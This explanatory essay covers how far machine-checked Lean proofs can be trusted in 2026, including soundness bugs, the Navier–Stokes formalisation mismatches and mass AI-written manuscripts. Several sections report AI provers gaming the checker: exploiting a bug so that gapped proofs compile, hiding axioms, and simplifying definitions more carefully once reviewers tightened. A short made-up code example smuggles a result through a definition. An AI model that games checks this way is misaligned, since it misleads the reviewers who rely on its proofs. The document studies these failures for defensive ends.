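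Some proofs need a larger trusted base than others. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026) concerns the fewest multiplications needed to multiply two 3-by-3 grids of numbers, in an arithmetic that has only the numbers 0 and 1. The proof requires so much calculation that it uses a Lean feature called `native_decide`, which runs a calculation as a compiled program and accepts the answer without a kernel check. This is 100 to 1,000 times faster, but a reader also has to trust Lean's compiler and runtime, the C compiler and an arithmetic library, so Lean's main mathematical library, Mathlib, does not accept such proofs.

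The team behind the matrix proof demonstrated this risk with a toy checker whose compiled code no longer matched its definition, and Lean accepted a proof of `False`. They then re-ran about one per cent of each kind of calculation by a route that avoids the compiled library. They also describe a second formal proof in which the kernel evaluates every check, so the extra software no longer has to be trusted.

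Bugs can also come from code that seems unrelated to logic. In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, which shows Lean accepting a nonsensical proof of the theorem. The fault was in a low-level function that extracts pieces of text, and the company stresses that the kernel's logic was not to blame. Its staff found the fault while experimenting with code review using OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

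*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes a project that relies on Lean's kernel alone to check its mathematics, with no human ever reviewing a proof. The project bans `native_decide` and checks every theorem's axioms, so a person has to check only whether the kernel accepted the proof and whether the statement is the intended one. Part of the route to a chip design lies outside Lean, where the project relies on other software to confirm that two versions of the circuit are equivalent.

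### Lean's other soundness bugs of 2026

Apart from the Collatz bug, Lean's developers fixed seven soundness bugs between 22 July and 14 September. The Lean Language Reference's release notes *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) and *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describe these bugs. The table also gives their effect on other checkers, including comparator, the tool that the developers recommend for proofs from an untrusted source. Comparator takes the theorem's statement from a trusted file, checks that the submitted proof proves exactly that statement, and allows only a short list of axioms.

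| Fixed in | Fault | Effect on other checkers | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1 (22 July) | The kernel allowed a stray variable in one kind of definition | Comparator unaffected | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol |
| 4.33.0 (10 August) | Fault in the system that divides code into modules | Comparator unaffected | Not stated |
| 4.33.0 | The kernel could misjudge whether a type held statements or data | Comparator affected, unless nanoda ran as well | Not stated |
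| 4.33.0 | Names could clash with the kernel's own internal names | Comparator unaffected | Not stated |
| 4.34.0 (14 September) | The kernel's answer to a query could depend on earlier queries | Nanoda caught both known exploits | Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, with internal models |
| 4.34.0 | The kernel skipped a safeguard when it could not classify a term | Nanoda accepted the false proof too | Selsam, with internal models |
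| 4.34.0 | A memory counter could overflow | Checkers that do not use Lean's runtime unaffected | Selsam, with internal models |

AI models helped find at least four of these seven bugs and helped build the Collatz exploit. Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers, suggested that the Lean and nanoda bugs surfaced within days of each other because models strong enough to find them had just become available. That would also explain the whole cluster, although more people were looking for such bugs once the disproof became news.

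Other proof assistants have had such bugs too. In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, written just after the Collatz episode, Isabelle's creator Lawrence Paulson says that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many others, and that someone might find a monstrous new one the next day.

### When the search is aimed at the checker

According to the September release notes, all three of Selsam's bugs need a deliberately constructed input, so they matter only to people who check proofs from untrusted sources. When mathematicians wrote nearly all formal proofs, few people had a reason to construct such an input. *Lean4Lean* (2024) explains that bugs like these tend to survive where the developer never considered that an error was possible, and so wrote no test.

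AI changes this because developers train theorem-proving models by rewarding them for proofs that Lean accepts. In December 2025 Jason Rute warned on the Lean community's discussion board (Zulip Chat Archive, 2025) that an AI might use anything from a simple trick to a true soundness bug to make a bad proof look believable, though he added that this had been rare so far.

It had already happened with a bug in Lean's front end. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) traces at least three of the proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an AI prover trained in this way, to this bug, which let proofs with gaps compile. Lean's developers have since fixed it.

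An experiment with the same prover suggests that a better search finds more of these loopholes. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) compares two ways of using a model on 659 problems from a university mathematics competition. In the first, the model writes many complete proofs. In the second, a guided search builds proofs in stages and concentrates on the most promising ones. The team then used Lean to list the axioms each accepted proof relied on, to expose hidden gaps.

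With the larger of two search budgets, plain sampling appeared to solve 18 problems, but 8 of the proofs depended on the loophole. The guided search produced 19 proofs that depended on it. With the smaller budget, plain sampling produced 4 such proofs and the guided search produced 11. The guided search exploited the loophole more often without being told to, because it was better at finding proofs that Lean accepts.

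Listing the axioms caught all of these cases, but it would not have caught the Collatz disproof. Comparator also makes this check, but according to the July release note, the kernel bug could get past Comparator.

Testing can't rule out further bugs of this kind. *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (Kang and Kim, 2026) explains that you can show that a theorem has a proof by producing one and checking it, but showing that a program has no exploit requires covering every possible input, which no finite list of passed tests does. Only a proof about the program itself could show that it has none. A better AI searcher may find an exploit sooner, but its failure to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

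### Stricter kernels, more kernels and verified kernels

Lean's developers responded first by adding checks. The kernel now checks some of the rules it generates and limits the size of the numbers it will compute. Lean also refuses to build with old versions of an outside arithmetic library, because their bugs could in rare cases lead to unsound results. Several of these changes address no known exploit.

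Other programmers have been writing more kernels. By late November 2026 the Lean Kernel Arena, a public test bench, listed 36 entries, some of them variants of the same program. They include checkers written in COBOL, Fortran and the typesetting language TeX. The arena runs each entry on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. Nine entries accepted at least one invalid proof, while the official kernel and nanoda accepted none. This result is useful, but the arena only tests invalid proofs that somebody has already thought of.

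The arena also includes 30 corner cases for which it sets no correct answer. Soon after the project began, Breitner wrote in a Zulip Chat Archive thread (2026) that he expected to find more cases where nobody could say whether the official kernel's behaviour was a requirement or just a programmer's choice. If nobody has written down exactly what a checker must do, two checkers can disagree without either being wrong.

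The most ambitious remedy is to prove a checker correct. Mario Carneiro's lean4lean project aims to do this for Lean, but the POPL 2026 talk *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean* explained that Lean's theory was not yet fully understood and that nobody had formalised the proof of its soundness. The Collatz bug in lean4lean shows that the work is unfinished, because a complete proof of correctness would have had to deal with it.

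Proving that a checker is correct can expose bugs in it. Users can load small programs into the core of the Linux operating system, and a system called BCF lets a program carry a proof that it is safe. *Keel* (2026) presents a replacement for BCF's proof checker, which its developers proved correct. While doing so, they discovered 13 bugs in the original. They found one when they could not prove a rule valid because the original rule lacked a necessary condition. They also found that 7.2 per cent of the proof steps in BCF's own test files went unchecked. Linux accepted forged proofs with the old checker but rejected them with Keel.

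A verified checker still has a trusted base, which includes the tool that verified it and the formal description of what a correct checker does. Kang and Kim note that, in general, a proof of safety moves the remaining risk elsewhere and does not eliminate it. Verification still helps because people can examine a short description instead of all the checker's code.

### Was the trust misplaced?

DeMillo and Lipton think it was. They have argued since 1979 that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, criticising and using it, and that machine checking cannot replace this. In their view, the summer's bugs show that users must blindly trust a chain of software, from the kernel down to the compiler and operating system. They fear a "Single Point of Collapse", in which a false lemma enters a shared library, nobody reads it, and a large body of later mathematics comes to depend on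 it.

They are right that a single undetected bug could do this. But the errors a kernel bug lets through are easier to find than those a careless referee misses. Once the developers fix the kernel, anyone can run the new version over the whole library, and it will reject every proof that relied on the bug, including those no person has read. In the arena's measurements, the official kernel re-checks Mathlib in about 34 minutes of processor time, and the fastest checker takes about one minute. If a journal learned that one of its referees had been careless, somebody would have to reread every paper that referee had reviewed.

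Other people are reassured by the speed of the response, since the disproof lasted three days and the repair took an hour. However, this error was easy to notice because Kumar announced an extraordinary result, so experts looked for a mistake. A false lemma deep inside a long and otherwise plausible proof would have attracted much less attention.

Two specialists in formal verification, who signed as Max and Thomas, have bet US$256 on whether such a case will occur. Max wins if, within a year of their announcement, someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof of a significant result that passes comparator but is false or subtly misstated. At least two experienced Lean programmers must also discuss the proof without anyone finding the flaw for at least 48 hours. The year ends in the second half of 2027.

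Max expects companies to train their models heavily on formal proofs, and he thinks that models trained by reward learn to cheat. Thomas, who reviews Lean code for a living, agrees that AI systems will probably cheat and that more soundness bugs will be found. He expects people to notice, because Lean lets them inspect a suspicious proof in many ways and an exploit rarely looks normal in all of them. The faulty definition in the Collatz disproof, for instance, produces an error as soon as someone writes it out as ordinary Lean code. He is less confident that people would notice a small exploit in a very large proof, because language models can easily generate 100 million lines of code.

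## Whether the checked code matches the paper in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

Even a bug-free kernel confirms only that a formal proof establishes a formal statement. Mathematicians write their claims and arguments in ordinary prose, so somebody still has to compare the prose with the code. Three researchers made this comparison for OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations and found differences.

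### What OpenAI published

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid, treated as a continuous substance. For about 90 years nobody knew whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth must stay smooth, or whether its speed could grow without limit in a finite time, which mathematicians call a blow-up. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth US$1 million.

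The official formulation has four statements, A to D, and proving any one of them settles the prize problem. A and B assert that smooth flows stay smooth when no outside force acts on them. C and D assert that a flow can break down under a smooth outside force. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (8 September 2026) announced that an internal AI system had proved C and D. In its solution, a smooth force sets a resting fluid in motion, and a vortex spirals inward, growing thinner and faster until its speed becomes infinite while its energy stays finite. The result does not settle whether a flow can break down without an outside force, so "fluids can blow up" is broader than what OpenAI proved.

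About 10,000 agents working at once found the proof in 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra, a less capable OpenAI model, then spent 17 hours putting the argument into Lean and verifying it. OpenAI published a 166-page paper and the Lean code together.

Most mathematicians believe the result because of the code. On the day of the announcement, Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that the Lean check had given them confidence, though further scrutiny was still to come. Two weeks later, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that few of them thought the proof was wrong. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR that the code had compiled as expected and that there seemed to be a consensus on this basis. The same mathematicians found the paper very hard to read.

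According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, readers don't have to trust the company about the mathematics, because anyone can check the Lean proof by machine. That is right for a reader who also compares the final Lean theorem with statement C. Compiling the code confirms that the theorem is proved, but doesn't check whether it matches statement C.

### Two kinds of faithfulness

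Autoformalisation is the use of AI to translate ordinary mathematical text into a proof assistant's language. The translation is statement-faithful if the formal theorem means the same as the author's claim, and argument-faithful if the formal proof also follows the author's argument for that claim.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, showed how easily a translation can be faithful to a statement but not to the argument. Their simplest example is the claim that

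x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1.

The claim is true, but they gave OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT a wrong proof of it. The wrong proof factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asserts that neither factor is negative. At x = 0 this product is −1, while the original expression is 1, so the factorisation is wrong. The factor x − 1 is also negative for every x below 1. They asked the chatbot to write this argument in Lean and to supply code that compiles. It returned a correct proof, which used the right factorisation, (x + 1)(x − 1)². A proof along those lines looks like this:

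```
theorem cubic (x : ℝ) (hx : -1 ≤ x) : 0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
  have h : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x + 1) * (x - 1)^2 := by ring
  rw [h]
  exact mul_nonneg (by linarith) (sq_nonneg (x - 1))
```

The command `ring` confirms the factorisation by multiplying it out. `linarith` uses x ≥ −1 to prove that x + 1 is not negative, `sq_nonneg` is the lemma that a square is never negative, and `mul_nonneg` combines the two to show that the product is not negative.

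If the chatbot had kept the user's factorisation, `ring` would have failed and exposed the mistake. Instead the chatbot repaired the argument without being asked, so a user who checked only that the Lean code compiled would have concluded that the written proof was right. The same could happen with Alfred Kempe's flawed proof of the four-colour theorem. Because the theorem is true, an AI told to make Kempe's proof compile could substitute a later, correct one and leave the flaw in the written text.

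Translating a correct proof into Lean can also change its argument. Bastounis and colleagues gave the chatbot a proof that the trace of A² (the sum of the entries on its diagonal) is never negative when A is a symmetric table of real numbers. Their proof first changes coordinates so that only the diagonal entries of A, its eigenvalues, are non-zero, and then adds up their squares. The Lean version skips the change of coordinates and adds up the squares of all the original entries. For the table with rows (1, 2) and (2, 3), the eigenvalues are 2 + √5 and 2 − √5, and their squares add up to 18, as do the squares of the entries, 1 + 4 + 4 + 9. The Lean proof is also valid, but Lean has not checked the user's change of coordinates.

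### Four derivatives in the paper and five in the code

The Navier–Stokes files contain similar differences, including one in Lemma 8.6 of the paper. The proof of that lemma starts from a function F that repeats in two directions, like wallpaper, and requires a function φ whose rate of change along the fixed direction (√2 − 1, 1) equals F.

A repeating function is a sum of waves. Two whole numbers, k₁ and k₂, count how often each wave repeats in the two directions. To get φ from F, one divides the strength of each wave by

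(√2 − 1)k₁ + k₂

and by a constant. This divisor is never zero for the waves in F, but it can be tiny. For the wave (12, −5) it is about −0.029, so the division makes the wave 34 times stronger. For (29, −12) it is about 0.012, and the wave becomes 82 times stronger. In general, the strengthening is at most proportional to 1 + |k|, where |k| is the length of (k₁, k₂).

The smoothness of F compensates for this. With each additional bounded derivative of F, its waves weaken by one more power of |k|. Bounding m derivatives of φ uses up m of these powers, and the division uses one more. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, the remaining terms shrink like 1/(1 + |k|)³. The number of waves with |k| near r grows in proportion to r, so the total behaves like the sum of r × 1/r³, or 1/r², which is finite. The paper therefore bounds m derivatives of φ by m + 4 derivatives of F.

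The Lean code bounds the derivatives of φ of order m using up to m + 5 derivatives of F. It relies on an auxiliary lemma whose terms shrink like 1/(1 + |k₁| + |k₂|)⁴, and the fourth power requires one more derivative. To bound φ itself, where m is 0, the paper needs four derivatives of F and the code needs five. The Lean version is weaker because it assumes more about F to reach the same conclusion. Bastounis and colleagues found the fifth derivative in several related Lean theorems, so it is not a slip in one line.

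The reasoning for four derivatives looks sound, since the sum of 1/r² is finite. But Lean has not checked it, so anyone who uses the paper's version in other work has to rely on the written proof.

### A different bound on the pressure

The other mismatch lies in the part of the paper that rules out rival solutions. Statement C requires this part because, even if one flow blows up, another with the same start and force might stay smooth. The paper therefore takes two solutions and proves that the difference between their velocities, w, is zero.

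One step bounds the contribution of the pressure near the edge of a large ball of radius R. The bound uses B, a measure of how large w is in that region. In the paper it is

(C/R) × [(B + 1)√B + R^(−3/4) B^(3/4)]

and in the Lean code it is

C × [(√B + 1)(A/R + 1/R²) + R^(−7/4) B^(3/4)].

The constant C does not depend on R and may differ between the two versions. The last terms agree once the 1/R in the paper's version is multiplied in. The rest differs, and the code's version contains an extra quantity, A, which measures how steeply w varies. For example, if R is 10, B is 1 and both constants are 1, the paper's bound is about 0.22 whatever A is, while the code's bound is about 0.24 if A is 1 and about 2.04 if A is 10.

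A comes from a different method of proof. The paper cites a published theorem about an operation called the Riesz transform. The Lean proof uses only an easier special case of that theorem and makes up the difference with an estimate that involves the derivative of w. The likely reason is that a paper can cite a theorem, but the Lean proof has to contain a proof of it unless the library already has one. An AI whose task is to make the code compile therefore has good reason to choose the easier fact. The Lean version is stronger in one respect, since it holds at every moment in the time interval and the paper's holds at almost every moment.

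Bastounis and colleagues found both mismatches with the help of GPT-6 Astra, the model that had written the Lean code. They told it that they suspected a mistranslation and asked it to point out any discrepancies, and each answer took about three minutes. A prompt like that can lead a model to agree with its user, so the answers alone would be poor evidence. But the researchers then compared the paper with the code themselves, which they describe as delicate and very time-consuming, and anyone can read the two sets of formulas. They also predict, from preliminary examinations only, that OpenAI's companion proof about the Euler equations for fluids without viscosity contains substantial mistranslations.

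### How much the mismatches matter

Bastounis and colleagues object to treating the Lean code as verification of OpenAI's paper. They accept that the code supports the theorem, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. OpenAI describes its code repository as containing formalisations of "the results presented in" the paper, which a reader could easily take to include Lemma 8.6 as printed.

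Neither mismatch matters to someone who only wants to know whether statement C is true, because Lean has checked a correct proof of it. The mismatch matters a good deal to readers who want to apply the pressure bound to another equation or learn the method from the paper. The printed bound has had no formal check. These readers need the checked argument to match the printed one, and the 17 hours of formalisation did not provide that. Thomas Hales's formal proof of the Kepler conjecture also differed from the original, but his team had rewritten the proof on purpose and told readers that the original remained unverified.

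The Lean proof doesn't guarantee that the written proof is correct, but it is some evidence. Bastounis and colleagues go too far in holding that a correct formal proof gives no information about whether the written one is correct. The Lean proof shows that the paper does not argue for a false theorem. In both of their examples, the code also proves an estimate close to the printed one, so if the printed version were wrong, the author might be able to replace it with Lean's. A referee is still needed, but one who knows that the theorem is true can concentrate on whether the steps hold as written.

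### Whether faithful translation is harder than the halting problem

Bastounis and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that no AI could ever translate all mathematical text faithfully, because resolving its ambiguities is harder than the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given computer program will eventually finish or run for ever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case.

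Their example is a short passage that a textbook might contain. The author has a list of polynomials, picks one, and defines n as the smallest natural number for which the equation "polynomial = 0" has no solution in natural numbers. The author then defines r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that, obviously,

(r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

If the polynomial is x² + y² − n, the passage makes sense. The equation has solutions for n = 0, 1 and 2 but not for n = 3, so r is 1/4 and both sides equal 25/16. If the polynomial is x + y − n, x = n, y = 0 is always a solution, so every n has a solution and r does not exist.

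Lean accepts the passage in both cases if the translator uses the library's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers. That function returns 0 when the set is empty. With x + y − n, Lean therefore sets n to 0 and r to 1, and confirms that 4 = 4. The proof is valid even though the textbook's r does not exist.

A translator that always gives the right answer would have to know, for every polynomial, whether there is an n for which the equation has no solution. Mathematicians have shown that a polynomial equation can encode a computer program, so that the equation has a solution exactly when the program halts on input n. The translator would then have to know whether the program runs for ever on at least one input. Even a device that answered every halting question would not be enough. One could ask it about the inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the search would find any input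 on which the program ran for ever. But if the program halted on every input, the search would never end, and nobody could tell whether it had simply not gone far enough. The proof by Bastounis and colleagues covers polynomials with at least nine unknowns besides n. They then build harder versions of the passage that lie above any fixed level on a standard scale of difficulty.

The theorem is sound, but it limits translation less than its informal summary suggests. It applies only to a translator that must, for every possible text, either translate it faithfully or correctly refuse. It does not cover a translator that may answer "I don't know whether this number exists", or one that writes the presupposition into the formal statement, as in "there is a smallest n with this property, and for that n the identity holds". Writing that sentence in Lean does not require knowing whether n exists.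 If n does not exist, the sentence is false and no sound kernel will accept a proof of it. The difficulty then moves from translating the passage to proving it.

A limit over all texts also does not stop a person from checking one short statement, just as Turing's theorem has not stopped programmers from proving that particular programs finish. Human readers cannot decide every polynomial in the example any better than an AI can, but a competent referee would ask the author to show that n exists. According to Bastounis and colleagues, Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines. Its statement, that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2, takes one line. The theorem about ambiguity gives no reason to doubt that this line expresses what Fermat meant.

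Lean gives default values to some expressions that would otherwise be meaningless, so a translator trying to write code that compiles may end up using one. This problem gets worse as the amount of text grows.

### What went wrong in 26 textbooks

The largest test so far comes from Meta. Rammal, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale*, describe a system that used AI agents to formalize 26 textbooks, spending about a week on each. It produced roughly 45,000 Lean declarations (definitions, lemmas and theorems) and reported success on 2,855 of the 4,007 statements it identified in the books, or 71 per cent. The rate ranged from 40 per cent for a book on Lie groups to 99 per cent for one on real analysis.

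Besides compiling the code, the system traced which declarations depended on which, checked for hidden axioms, and flagged empty definitions and theorems that assumed what they should have proved. Three language models then scored each statement for faithfulness. Rammal and colleagues also had human experts inspect one book, and the experts' findings matched the automatic scores.

Bastounis and colleagues quote comments from the Lean community's discussion board by users who looked at other books and disagreed sharply. Jack McCarthy examined a book with a reported success rate of 56 per cent and could not find one statement without a fatal error. In Meta's results, only *Geometry of Manifolds* fits this figure, with 40 successes among 72 statements. Brian Nugent found that the successes in the algebraic geometry book, about 60 per cent, were exactly the results that Lean's library already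 contained. The comments suggest that three AI judges can pass more than half of a book's statements when a specialist finds none of them accurate. However, they come from individuals and concern only two of the 26 books, so they do not refute the figure for real analysis, which the library covers well.

Rammal and colleagues describe how this can happen. Some agents gave a difficult basic object, such as a manifold (a space that looks flat at close range), an oversimplified definition, which every later theorem about that object then used. Others hid axioms deep in the code. When the reviewing agents became stricter, the agents under review hid things more carefully. The overall success rate is also generous in that it counts theorems that rely on other statements in the book whose proofs are missing.

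An agent can smuggle in a result without using any axiom at all. This made-up example "proves" that there are infinitely many prime numbers:

```
structure PrimeTheory where
  larger : ∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p, p > n ∧ Nat.Prime p

theorem infinitely_many_primes (T : PrimeTheory) (n : ℕ) :
    ∃ p, p > n ∧ Nat.Prime p := T.larger n
```

The first two lines define a "prime theory" as something that comes with a larger prime for every number n. The theorem assumes a prime theory is given and takes the larger prime from it. Lean accepts this, and the command that lists axioms shows nothing unusual, because the unproved step is in the definition. The trick is obvious in an example this short, but it is harder to see in a library of 45,000 declarations, where the definition and the theorem may be in different files.

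Lean catches some translation errors but misses others. If a translator forgets an assumption that the theorem needs, the formal statement is usually false, and nobody can prove it. If the translator adds an assumption that the book does not make, the statement becomes easier to prove, and Lean accepts the proof. An AI that keeps trying until the code compiles will therefore remove errors of the first kind and keep those of the second.

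Benchmarks, the sets of problems on which developers compare AI provers, can contain errors that make a prover's score too low or too high. Suppose a problem asks for a proof that n − 1 + 1 = n and is formalised for Lean's natural numbers. Lean has no negative natural numbers and defines 0 − 1 as 0, so for n = 0 the left side is 1 and the statement is false. No prover can legitimately solve the problem. If a mistyped assumption contradicts itself, any prover can solve the problem without doing the mathematics, which raises its score.

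### Remedies and what each one misses

The simplest remedy is to translate the code back into words and compare the result with the original, as Eigner and colleagues propose. For the cubic example this gives "for every real number x of at least −1, x³ − x² − x + 1 is at least 0", which anyone can compare with the claim. The method works less well when the code uses familiar names for the wrong things. If an agent has defined "manifold" as something simpler, a back-translation that repeats the word will look right. The translator therefore has to spell out every definition, which soon makes the text long.

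Bastounis and colleagues object that back-translation needs its own faithfulness check. They are right that it therefore can't guarantee faithfulness, but a second translation still helps, because an error goes unnoticed only if both translations hide it, which is less likely if a different model or a person does the second one. Back-translation could also be used to write the paper. If OpenAI had written its paper from the Lean proof, the estimates in the text would probably have matched the code, although somebody would still have had to check the wording, and the paper might have been even harder to read.

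Another test is to change one hypothesis and see whether the proof fails. In the cubic example, replacing −1 with −2 makes the claim false, since the expression is −9 at x = −2, and the Lean proof fails at `linarith`. In the textbook passage about r, no such n exists if the polynomial x² + y² − n is replaced with x + y − n, yet the Lean proof still compiles. This should alert a reviewer that the proof never depended on n existing.

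A proof that still works after a change is not always suspect, because authors often assume more than they need. If a book had stated the cubic claim only for positive x, the proof would also work for x of at least −1, and nothing would be wrong. The test also misses the prime-number trick. Deleting the assumption that a "prime theory" is given breaks the proof, but a sound proof also breaks when a hypothesis it needs is deleted. Only someone who knows that the textbook makes no such assumption will notice the problem.

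That leaves expert review of definitions and statements. Gloeckle and colleagues, who formalised a single textbook before the 26, argue that a person checking a formalised publication needs to read only the few dozen lines containing its definitions and final theorems. This suits the Navier–Stokes result, which has one main claim in a well-known official wording, but not a library. At an assumed five minutes each, a reviewer would need about 330 hours for the 4,007 statements in Meta's textbooks. All 45,000 declarations would take 3,750 hours, or roughly two working years, and few people know both Lean and the mathematics well enough to review them.

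Reviewers can save time by asking for proofs of simple facts that ought to hold under each definition, as the Flyspeck team did. For a manifold, they might ask for proofs that a sphere is one and that two crossing lines are not. An empty definition fails the second test because it counts everything as a manifold. A subtler mistake passes if nobody thinks of the fact that would expose it.

None of this checks whether a written argument matches the code. Somebody has to link each numbered lemma in the paper to a Lean theorem and compare the two. An AI can do much of the searching, as the three-minute answers about the Navier–Stokes files suggest, and a person can then look at the differences it reports. The person will miss any difference the AI overlooks, unless they compare all 166 pages with the code.

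When the comparison reveals a mismatch, the repair may be small. OpenAI could restate Lemma 8.6 with five derivatives, which are enough for the Lean proof, or formalise the sharper version with four. Either change would give the printed lemma a formal check.

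## OpenAI's 722 manuscripts and a Riemann Hypothesis proof too long to read

The researchers who compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with its code had only one paper to check. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts, and on 20 November a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that existed only as code. Both contained far more mathematics than people could read, so trust in them depended heavily on what a machine had checked.

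### What OpenAI released

OpenAI gave about 4,000 problems to an internal model that the public cannot use. It published the results it judged significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The manuscripts fall into 372 "result families". A family can include a main result, companion arguments, consequences and alternative proofs, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains. Most results came from one fixed procedure, which on average used as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

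Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reported that about 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean proof. OpenAI warned that some of the others might contain errors.

Within a day OpenAI took three of the manuscripts down. A sign error had broken a step in the reasoning of one, as well as a construction on which the other two depended, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised fourteen others. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) lists the changes as repaired proofs, corrected claims, clearer hypotheses and dependencies, and one outdated citation. The withdrawals left 719 manuscripts, and press reports in late November still counted three withdrawn.

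Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credits an internal audit. Infobae, relaying Scientific American, credits outside experts. If the audit found it, OpenAI could have delayed publication by a day or so and corrected all seventeen manuscripts before anyone else read them.

### Whether Lean would have caught the errors

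Journalists have not reported whether any of the seventeen had a Lean proof. The three withdrawn manuscripts very probably did not, because if Lean had accepted proofs of their main theorems, OpenAI could have kept the theorems and rewritten the text to follow the code. It is harder to guess about the fourteen revised ones, because a manuscript can have a valid Lean proof and a faulty written argument.

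Even if all three withdrawn manuscripts lacked Lean proofs, that would be weak evidence that the Lean-checked results are more reliable, because a single sign error caused all three withdrawals. If errors were equally common in manuscripts with and without Lean proofs, one error would have a 58 per cent chance of falling among those without. The fourteen revised manuscripts could provide stronger evidence. If their errors were unrelated and equally common in both groups, the probability that none of the fourteen had a Lean proof would be 0.58¹⁴, or about 1 in 2,000. OpenAI could make this comparison possible by publishing which corrected manuscripts had Lean proofs.

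A clear difference could still have several explanations. Formalising is easier in fields where Lean's library, Mathlib, already has the definitions, and the proofs in those fields may be easier to get right anyway. Coverage seems uneven. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and a long-standing advocate of Lean, looked at thirty manuscripts in his area. Infobae reports that he thought only seven were relevant and that only one had a Lean proof.

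OpenAI may also have tried to formalise more results than it managed to, and failed with some because the proofs were wrong. The unchecked group would then contain more errors because Lean had kept those proofs out of the checked group, which is a point in Lean's favour. But readers also tend to look harder for mistakes in work no machine has checked, which would exaggerate the difference between the groups.

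The withdrawals show how quickly an error can spread when one system writes papers that build on each other. A paper can cite a construction from another paper, and its readers have no reason to check the signs in the original. In Lean, the second proof must either use a finished proof of the construction or state the construction as an assumption, which a reviewer can find. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that he was not surprised an error had spread between manuscripts. He thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified ones first.

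Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about the results without a Lean proof.

### The problems the model did not solve

OpenAI published more about its process than journals usually ask of mathematicians. It gave estimates of its computing use, the number of problems attempted and shortened summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of the 372 families. But an advisory group of mathematicians OpenAI had consulted wanted AI companies to disclose the model, the prompts and the computing time. OpenAI didn't name the model, and Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that it also left out the prompts and the computing time for each problem.

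OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Outsiders can't test this because they can't run the model. Sutherland advised people to treat such claims as "unverified" until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results.

None of this affects whether a proof is correct, since a reader can check a proof without knowing what prompt produced it. But it does affect what people can conclude about the model, as does OpenAI's decision not to list the problems the model failed to solve. The company says there were thousands, and Sutherland thinks it should publish them too.

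In experimental science, hiding failed attempts undermines the published result, because the attempt that succeeded may have done so by chance. A correct proof stays correct however many other attempts failed. But suppose one model solves 372 of 400 problems and another solves 372 of 4,000. If both companies publish only the successes, the two releases could look identical, and a mathematician deciding whether to pay for one of the models would have no way to tell which one usually fails.

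The figure of three hours per result has the same weakness. If the failed attempts took as long as the successful ones, 4,000 attempts would have taken 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours for each of the 372 families. The success rate isn't 372 out of 4,000 either, because OpenAI left out results it didn't consider significant.

For results without a Lean proof, the chance that a published proof is right also depends on how many wrong proofs the model wrote. Suppose a reviewer passes 90 per cent of correct proofs and 2 per cent of wrong ones. If a model writes 400 correct proofs and 400 wrong ones, the reviewer passes 360 correct and 8 wrong, so about 1 in 46 of the published proofs is wrong. If it writes 400 correct proofs and 3,600 wrong ones, the reviewer passes 360 correct and 72 wrong, so 1 in 6 is wrong. A proof checker largely removes this problem because it rejects practically all wrong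 proofs, however many there are.

Several mathematicians also suggested to Scientific American that the model had posed some of the problems itself, because some were so specific, or so contrary to expert opinion, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine on this point. If the mathematicians are right, the 4,000 problems are not a fixed test, since a model that chooses its own questions may favour ones it can answer.

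OpenAI had released results selectively before. In August it published solutions to ten old problems and said that each had cost less than US$2,000. Willison (2026) pointed out that it had not said how many other problems it had spent US$2,000 on without success. By contrast, *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how in February the company tried all ten problems in First Proof, a challenge set by outside experts. Anyone could count the failures, although experts still had to judge whether each proof was right.

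OpenAI's most secretive release came on 26 October, when it announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework behind particle physics, exists. A committee of physicists withheld the 1,147-page text for about a month (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, 2026; *The Shepherds Release the Flock*).

### Too much for the available readers

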